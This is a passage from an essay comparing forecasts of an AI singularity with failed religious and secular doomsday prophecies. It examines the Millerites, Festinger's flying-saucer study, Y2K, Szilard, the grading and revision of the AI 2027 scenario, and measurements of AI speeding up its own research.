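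A commenter in *contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommends using only the cases that belong to all of the proposed reference classes. For predictions about machines, these might be forecasts of a transformation that technical experts made from measured trends. The remaining cases are more relevant but fewer. If the forecaster adds conditions until no past cases remain, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which reflects complete ignorance and is no reason to believe that the prediction has an even chance.

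Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people had come to use the outside view to stop arguments. Someone names a class of past cases, reads off the failure rate, and says that further discussion of how self-improving machines might work can only make the estimate worse. He accepted this procedure for predictions about homework, where the many past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Nobody has shown that it works for events decades away that differ from every earlier case. For those, he preferred to reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

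He was right that the failure rate cannot end the discussion. As the arithmetic above shows, that rate supplies only the starting odds, which must then be adjusted for the evidence about machines. But his remedy, reasoning about causes, has a poor record too. It means taking the *inside* view, as the students who planned their essays in detail did when they went wrong. His conclusions were not always weak and vague, either. In 1996 he was sure enough of the singularity to leave the ethics of superhuman minds until after it.

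Another participant proposed collecting a large set of old long-range forecasts about science and technology and counting how many came true, which would replace the guesswork with data. Armstrong and Sotala later did part of this for AI with their database.

### Forecasts that nobody could live to confirm

If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who looks back at such forecasts will therefore find that all of them were wrong, whether the danger was great or small. Researchers call this blind spot the "anthropic shadow".

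People disagree about how much this weakens the record. Some hold that survivors can learn nothing about the danger from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad suggests that they can learn something. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose rather than by luck. Likewise, the world's survival would be remarkable if it had faced many large risks of extinction, and less so if the risks were small.

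Whichever view is right, it makes little difference to the 200 prophecies. Most religious prophets expected someone to be left, so their failures are ordinary ones. If Christ had returned in 1844, the Millerites would have been there to report it, and if the Rapture had happened in September 2025, both the saved and the abandoned would have noticed. The survivor problem doesn't apply to Kurzweil's forecast either, because he expects people to be alive after the singularity and able to check his date. It applies only to forecasts like Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which everyone dies. Even then, it removes a piece of evidence against them without showing that they are true.

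### AI researchers and climate scientists

If a long record of failure counts against everyone who predicts catastrophe, it should also count against climate scientists. In 2022 an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies tried to explain why it doesn't count against them, in an essay for effective altruists, people in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The essay was a response to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about 10 per cent from AI with the wrong aims and about 0.1 per cent from climate change.

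The student proposed a test: because predictions of the end have such a bad record, anyone who makes a new one must show how it differs from the others and why the difference makes it more credible. Evangelical prophets fail this test because they rely on the same scriptures as their predecessors. Climate scientists pass because others have checked their forecasts. In one assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all 17 correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. The student also noted that climate scientists expect familiar processes to continue, whereas people who predict a singularity expect a break with the past.

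The student argued that AI researchers fail the test because their field has repeatedly promised more than it delivered. The student was 95 per cent confident that the researchers' predictions parallel religious narratives, but unsure how much the parallel should lower their credibility.

The most damaging comment came from a reader who had worked on climate for nearly ten years. This reader said that climate circles had strong apocalyptic tendencies of their own, and that the student's essay had compared climate scientists' correct forecasts of intermediate steps, such as the rate of warming, with forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Many people had also been right about intermediate steps in AI, and neither field's predicted catastrophe had yet arrived. A fair test would compare the same kind of forecast in both fields.

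Another reader doubted that most climate scientists predict human extinction, at least in their scientific work. If that reader is right, the essay defended a claim that few climate scientists make. Campaigners do make it, and their record is no better than anyone else's. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* describes how well environmental apocalypticism has survived even though the end never seems to arrive, and quotes the critic Frank Kermode: "Apocalypse can be disconfirmed without being discredited." It also reports the philosopher Maarten Boudry's view that few people really believe in climate doom, because they do not act as if they do. If he is right, many of these warnings are slogans, and counting them as failed forecasts would tell us little about how well people forecast.

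A third reader asked whether scientists were prophets when they proposed the greenhouse effect in the 1820s, long before temperatures began to rise and before there was any record to check. The student answered that people already had good reason to worry about the destruction of nature, but this does not explain why anyone should have believed the physics. A better answer is that people can have good reason to believe a forecast based on a tested mechanism, even before it has a track record. When the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much extra carbon dioxide would warm the earth, he had no successful climate forecasts to cite, but he did have measurements of how gases absorb heat.

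Readers also listed recent cases of AI advancing faster than forecasters expected, such as the victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The student conceded that these made the warnings somewhat more credible, but still could not rank the danger above climate change until a machine with general intelligence existed. Under that rule, people would not prepare for the machine until it existed, which would be too late if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be no second attempt.

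### A century of secular alarms

Most of the 200 prophecies were religious, so a critic could make a stronger case with a record of warnings that cited science and industry. Ben Landau-Taylor assembles one in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He finds almost no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. Victorian intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 the fear became widespread, and its focus has since moved from aerial bombing to nuclear weapons, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, global warming and now AI. He estimates that people lose interest in each predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within twenty or thirty years.

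If all six alarms before AI count as independent failures, Laplace's rule gives the seventh a chance of 1 in 8. This is far higher than 0.5 per cent because there are only six cases. Landau-Taylor also mentions fears that never became popular, including runaway nanotechnology and particle accelerator accidents, and adding them would lower the figure. In any case, the six did not all fail in the same way.

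The fear of bombing was partly right. In a parliamentary debate in 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Aircraft did burn London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor calculates that the Second World War killed about seven per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies had fought with pikes and muskets. Baldwin's prediction would count as a failure on a list of failed apocalypses, even though his warning would have helped a Londoner who moved to the country because of it.

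Nuclear war has not happened, but it still may. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but poor evidence against a risk of 1 per cent.

Landau-Taylor says such a war would not end civilisation, and that evidence has weakened the theory of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun for years. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied. Some climate scientists still defend the theory. This warning can't yet be counted as a failure or a success, because no one has tested the theory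 on a burning city of the kind it describes.

The clearest mistake was about overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and food has become more plentiful. Ehrlich badly underestimated how much more farmers could grow, although high-yielding varieties of wheat were already spreading when he wrote. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials, and this has been nearly as wrong. Metals and fuels are more abundant today than they were then, because shortages raised prices, which led people to find new deposits and substitutes.

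The same book warned that pollution would poison the world, and Landau-Taylor also lists this among the apocalypses that never came. He explains that engineers developed filters for chimneys and better ways to treat waste, most wealthy countries made industry use them, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Campaigners' alarm helped bring about the laws. When people prevent a disaster, its absence is not evidence that the warnings were wrong.

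Landau-Taylor argues that each alarm begins with a sound argument that something *could* destroy civilisation if taken to an extreme, but that popular accounts then replace "possible in principle" with "happening soon", and nobody justifies the change. This is the most useful part of the essay, and it does not depend on the record of failed predictions. He accepts that the power to destroy increases with technology and that the world is therefore closer to such a catastrophe than it was in 1918, and he wants people to judge each case on its technical merits. For machines, this means asking for evidence about timing as well as for Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, which does not establish a date.

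### The year-2000 bug

Lists of failed doomsdays usually include 1 January 2000. Many of the computers that stored years as two digits would read "00" as 1900, so a program that subtracted birth years to find ages would have calculated that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Some people expected banks, power stations and air traffic control to fail together at midnight. The evangelical novelists Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins claimed that the resulting chaos would help the Antichrist gain power, though they changed their minds as the date approached.

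Midnight passed quietly after the enormous programme of repairs that Hughes describes. Either the danger was never serious or the repairs removed it, and the quiet outcome fits both explanations equally well. A list of failed predictions records only the outcome, so it can't show which explanation is right.

One way to tell a mistaken alarm from an averted disaster is to compare places that prepared thoroughly with places that did not. Italy and Russia started their Y2K repairs late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they reported few serious failures, which suggests that much of the American and British spending was wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and Russia relied less on computers, and that much of their software came from suppliers who had already corrected it for all their customers.

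The other method is to look at what happened where a fault remained. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated women's ages in early 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault could do serious harm, but this is far from showing that civilisation would have collapsed without the repairs.

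Engineers could learn all of this before midnight by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what it did, and they could then correct the program. The bug therefore belonged to two reference classes. Preachers expected the end on its date, as preachers had in 1844, but it was also a defect that anyone could reproduce on a test machine. In that respect it was unlike 1844, and the preachers' interest in it did not make the defect any less real.

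### Szilard and Rutherford

Sometimes the alarming forecast was correct and the reassuring one was wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus and the leading authority on it, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason, because physicists broke up nuclei by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

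The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany, read a report of the speech in London. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which countries fight a war with atomic bombs. Within weeks he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus split by one neutron released two neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that it could lead to a bomb.

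He did not know of any element that would behave in this way, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it might as well give up the patent. Weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter. Experiments in 1939 showed that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. A reactor in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

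In 1933 the outside view favoured Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power, over Szilard, who thought a chain reaction could produce it. Alchemists had promised to transform matter for centuries and had always failed, inventors had promised limitless power just as often, and Szilard had got part of his idea from a novel. But unlike the alchemists, he had a mechanism with one missing part, which experiments could find or rule out. He also took the missing part seriously as a problem, and nearly abandoned the idea because of it.

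One such case proves only that a forecast of this kind can come true. People remember Szilard because he was right, and nobody has counted the physicists whose equally neat ideas failed. Szilard's own later record is more mixed. In 1950 he warned that governments could surround hydrogen bombs with cobalt and spread enough lasting radioactivity to kill everyone on earth. Landau-Taylor objects that the weather would scatter the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. No government is known to have built such a bomb, so the disagreement has not been tested.

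## What forecasters do when a date passes

Critics of the singularity prediction suspect that its believers would never give it up, and would instead choose a new date whenever an old one passed, as some religious groups have done. Several of the forecasters' dates have now passed or are close, so their behaviour can be compared with that of the religious groups.

### Miller's dates

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in northeastern New York, predicted that Christ would return in about 1843. He based the date on the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the days to mean years and the cleansing to mean Christ's return, and he counted from a Persian decree of 457 BC. He began preaching the prediction in public in 1831.

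The Millerites' prediction became more precise after it had failed twice. Miller's final limit was 21 March 1844, and when that day passed, he moved it to 18 April. In August a follower, Samuel Snow, calculated that the exact day would be 22 October.

After 22 October 1844 passed, many people left the movement. Miller admitted his mistake but continued to expect Christ's return soon until he died in 1849. John T. Walsh taught that Christ had returned on the right day, but invisibly, and that the millennium had begun. Others decided that the sanctuary was in heaven and that Christ had started a new stage of his work there. In 1845, 61 delegates met in Albany to settle the movement's future, but the movement soon split. The largest branch, which became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, still teaches that the sanctuary is in heaven and has more than twenty million members.

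When Miller moved his date, the new one could also fail. Walsh and the Adventists protected their belief better by claiming that something had happened invisibly or in heaven, which nobody can check.

### The flying-saucer group

The best-known study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They predicted that committed believers who had each other's support would keep their belief after events disproved it, and would try harder to convert others in order to reassure themselves.

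To test this, the three men and several paid observers pretended to be believers and joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin thought extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful the day before.

No saucers came. Early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves. The psychologists reported that the group had kept its faith and begun to preach in earnest. A year later Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they know, and that they try to reduce it.

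In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Members had been recruiting long before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had published the prophecy in a magazine that September. The researchers' notes describe him telling visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, and adding, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" If the group was already recruiting this actively, its calls to the newspapers hardly show a change.

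The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead said in a long reply, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after that.

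Kelly's evidence of interference is strong because it comes from the researchers' notes. His claim that the belief quickly died is less certain. It rests partly on the absence of any defense of the prophecy in the 24 volumes compiled by followers of Martin, who taught for decades as Sister Thedra. Kelly found no record that Laughead formally recanted. He also counts as backtracking Martin's statement to a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and Laughead's suggestion that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". But Laughead was turning a physical rescue into a spiritual one, much as Walsh did with the return of Christ.

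Other research gives little support to the idea that people preach harder after a failed prediction. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its date passed, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully after their predictions failed. Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson, concluded that many groups survive. Kelly answers that scholars find surviving groups more easily than those that have vanished, and that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately.

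Religious believers don't always hold on to a prediction after it fails, so a critic cannot assume that people who predict a singularity will, even if they resemble religious believers in other ways.

### Three criteria

Three questions help to distinguish a forecast that responds to evidence from a belief that does not:

1. Did the forecaster fix the date beforehand and say what would count as the event?
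2. Does the forecast move earlier as well as later when new evidence arrives?
3. Could any result make the forecaster give up the belief?

Miller does well on the first, since everyone knew what the return of Christ would look like. He does badly on the second because he moved his date only after it had passed, and only to a later one. His followers differed on the third. Those who went home in 1844 gave up their belief in his date when it failed, while Walsh found a version of the belief that no result could disprove.

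A belief that fails all three could still be true. The criteria test whether the forecaster's confidence tells other people anything.

### Good, Vinge and More

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and that counts against his forecast. But "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent, so one failure does not show that his reasoning was bad.

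Vinge was more careful. In a 1993 essay he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but he added a range of 2005 to 2030 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making that prediction for thirty years. A forecast can never fail if its thirty years are always counted from the present. The thirty years from Vinge's essay ended in 2023 without a machine that generally surpassed people, so a critic can count his first statement as a miss, but the range still has four years to run.

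Vinge also described what people should see if he was wrong. Hardware improvements would level off early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue them. Very large software projects would keep failing, and even powerful computers would never "wake up". Critics could use these signs to argue against him before 2030, and they would give him a reason to change his mind.

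Max More's range, from 2020 to probably no later than 2100, is much harder to test. He told Kurzweil that he was more confident about general trends than about dates, and that technical forecasters tend to ignore economics, politics and culture. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. These are good reasons for a wide range, but few people who read the interview in 2002 will be alive in 2100. More noted that he would be in his eighties or nineties by his best guess, the middle of the century, and hoped he was being "unduly pessimistic".

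In the same published exchange with More, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect that by 2029 scientists would understand the brain in enough detail to recreate its powers. Companies have since built their most capable AI systems by training them on huge amounts of text and other data, without a detailed map of the brain. If a machine matches human intelligence by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year but largely wrong about the method, which is why a forecaster needs to specify more than a date.

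### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has left a much fuller record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which machines take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027.

Kokotajlo's own forecast had already moved by then. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's creators, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that its dates had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a third member of the team, said they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying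 to change". The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. On that reading, a slower outcome would not prove the team wrong, although their title made it easy to think it would.

*AI 2027* made many predictions that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with the pace the scenario had predicted. Overall, they put the actual pace at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted one.

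One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. The scenario had scores rising from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue rate exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion when the scenario had $18 billion. One graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown by the erroneous curve, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model actually used for the scenario.

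Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to revise the dates. January 2027 was about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the same progress takes about 32 months, which puts the full automation of programming in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17 per cent of the predicted amount. This measure matters more than the others because the whole scenario depends on machines speeding up their own development. Someone replying as one of the authors pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also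 explained that the research figure was low mainly because they now thought AI had helped less at the start of 2025 than they had assumed.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had more data, but it had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been far off. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring the current pace of progress but not for judging how well the project forecasts, since it could improve its record by waiting until its mistakes were old enough to drop.

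The authors also admitted that China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by the middle of 2026. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey question, because AI did seem to be on people's minds more than it had been a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters often find fault with a measure only after it has contradicted their forecast.

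### Forecasts that moved earlier

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Event | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
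| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for the work. A superhuman AI researcher meets roughly the same standard for all AI research. The rows for different events can't be compared directly, but between January and April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder earlier by more than a year. The subtitle of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

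Journalists sometimes reported these changes wrongly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of "substantial errors" in articles about their new model in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The confusion arose partly because the authors disagree with one another, so a reader who compares one author's date with another's can mistake the difference for a change in forecast.

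The largest shift came in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development down.

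Miller moved his date because the day had passed and nothing had happened, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs before the old dates arrived, in response to a measurement that had surprised them. In August Lifland was glad that he had trusted his instinct and forecast a later date than his earlier model did, but by November he had moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

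This is good evidence that forecasters respond to events, but not that they respond by the right amount. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the 80 per cent was a guess. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them were making up for not having reacted months earlier, when the AI companies had already described how fast they were working. Forecasters who follow the evidence closely should seldom need to move a date by three years at once.

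Kokotajlo also read too much into the agreement between his methods. In August he was struck that three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive had "independently" given nearly the same date. One used the length of tasks that AI can complete, another the help it gives programmers, and the third company revenue. But he had chosen the key numbers for all three himself. The team acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views, though its members had mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

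Other forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists, and forecasters with excellent tournament records, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it about a 9 per cent chance and the tournament forecasters about 2 per cent. In July 2025 systems built by Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score.

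Some forecasts have been too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a survey in which people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The respondents expected the best system to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it reached 81 per cent. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Believers in a coming apocalypse have usually erred by expecting it too soon, whereas AI forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress, at least on the intermediate steps. Because these steps fall short of the predicted transformation of human life, reaching or missing them cannot show whether it will follow.

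### Movable dates and definitions

A critic can reply that forecasters who revise their dates every few months are harder to refute than Miller was, because they will have moved the date before it passes. The AI Futures Project is open to this objection because it grades its scenario by measuring how fast events are following it, then adjusts the dates to match. If progress ran at half the predicted speed, the project would delay superintelligence but leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. The project also checks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has not said how large a departure would make it abandon the scenario.

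In August the project also announced that its future forecasts would assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This lets the authors call for a halt without having to predict whether anyone will listen. But it gives them an excuse if the date passes, since governments and companies always impose some restrictions. The excuse would be much weaker if they said beforehand how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

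Definitions can change as well. The definition of an automated coder depends on what a company would prefer to do in a choice it will probably never face. Its managers might disagree about the answer, and outsiders could not check it. Forecasters can also loosen a definition until the event counts as having already happened. Sam Altman thinks the singularity has already begun, but his version has no visible break, much as Walsh's return of Christ had no witnesses. Unlike Walsh, Altman was not trying to defend a failed date.

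Sceptics can do the reverse and raise the standard for intelligence each time a machine meets it, so they cannot lose the argument either. People once treated chess as a test of intelligence, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, many of them decided that chess had never required much of it.

One remedy is to fix the definition and let only the date vary. Metaculus, a website where people publish and update forecasts, fixed its definition of the first "general AI" in 2020. The system must talk with expert judges for two hours without them telling it from a person, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, and reach set scores on academic and programming tests. The forecasters' median date moved later between early 2025 and the middle of 2026, while Kokotajlo's moved later and then earlier again. The disadvantage of such an exact definition is that AI could transform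 scientific research and still not meet it because it couldn't build the car.

The critic's objection applies least to forecasts that give a date and a definition and leave no easy excuse for failure. The scenario's figures for 2025 qualify, and some of them were wrong. Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029 nearly qualify, although people could still argue about whether a particular machine was more intelligent than a person. More's range is so long that it is mostly safe from refutation. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, so they can't miss one. They could be proved wrong only if research refuted their premises, or if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone survived.

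The November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by then, and nobody has substantially slowed development, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have been wrong about something they both thought likely. The critics' suspicion would gain support if the two then announced that the researcher had arrived in a form outsiders could not detect, and lose support if they said which part of their reasoning had failed and became less confident in the rest.

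## The case that a real transition is approaching

Nobody has to wait until the end of 2027 to examine the reasons for expecting a transition. Defenders of the prediction say that the comparison with religious prophecy leaves these reasons out. Their counterargument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should judge a prediction by the mechanism it proposes and the evidence for that mechanism.
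2. The prediction about machines has a mechanism that researchers can state and partly measure.
3. Recent evidence favours the prediction.
4. Therefore, its likeness to religious prophecy cannot settle whether it is true.

The conclusion follows from the first premise alone, and a sceptic can accept it. Defenders need the other two premises to show that the prediction is also credible. The third is the easiest to dispute, because evidence for one part of a prediction may have no bearing on the rest.

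### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

The mechanism is Good's loop of machines that design better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but whether it would depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose a company stops adding staff and computers and leaves an AI to improve its own software. The first doubling of the software's efficiency takes 12 months, and every doubling also doubles the speed at which the AI does research. What happens next depends on how much more research each new doubling takes:

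| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | Progress speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Progress stays steady |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months | Progress fades |

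Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. In the top row, the AI's speed grows faster than the difficulty, so even an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months, though a real machine would reach some physical limit first. In the bottom row, an AI with the same ability to improve itself improves more and more slowly, so self-improvement does not have to lead to an explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call the top row "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up even if companies add no people or computing power. Companies are adding a lot of both. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so AI could improve quickly for some time without much help from recursive self-improvement.

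People who argue about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun often mean different things by the phrase. According to a research note for METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. The first kind has begun, but the companies that would have to build the second say that it has not.

### What the systems can do

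The best-known measurement of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR's January 2026 table gives only an hour for Sonnet 3.7.

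Anthropic says that the horizon now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours, or twelve working days, within a year. Anthropic describes these as tasks that the systems can "reliably" complete, but the systems fail at them half the time.

The longest horizons are the least certain. A system's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that are hard enough for the system to fail. It had too few for Claude Mythos Preview, so it reported only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and it treats any higher figure as unreliable. The true value could be 20 hours or 100, so this result doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

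Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one index. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is faster than before 2024, but the rate has been fairly steady since, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration should make it increase. One weakness of the index is that nobody knows how much useful work a point represents.

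### How much AI contributes to AI research

Tests like these show that AI is improving, but not whether it is speeding up its own development. Most of the evidence for that comes from AI companies, which have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 employees in its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

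A trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. AI systems have improved considerably since then, though people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Anthropic also has evidence that does not depend on anyone's impressions. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

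In another experiment, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97 after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

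Choosing the problem may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step, by showing Claude the work leading up to 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favoured Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

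Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although a judge from the same family might share the preferences of the models it judges.

The 52-fold speed-up also looks less impressive beside the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each gain of one per cent took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. The total would be more than 5,000 hours, though METR calls the estimate very uncertain. AI agents had contributed only a little.

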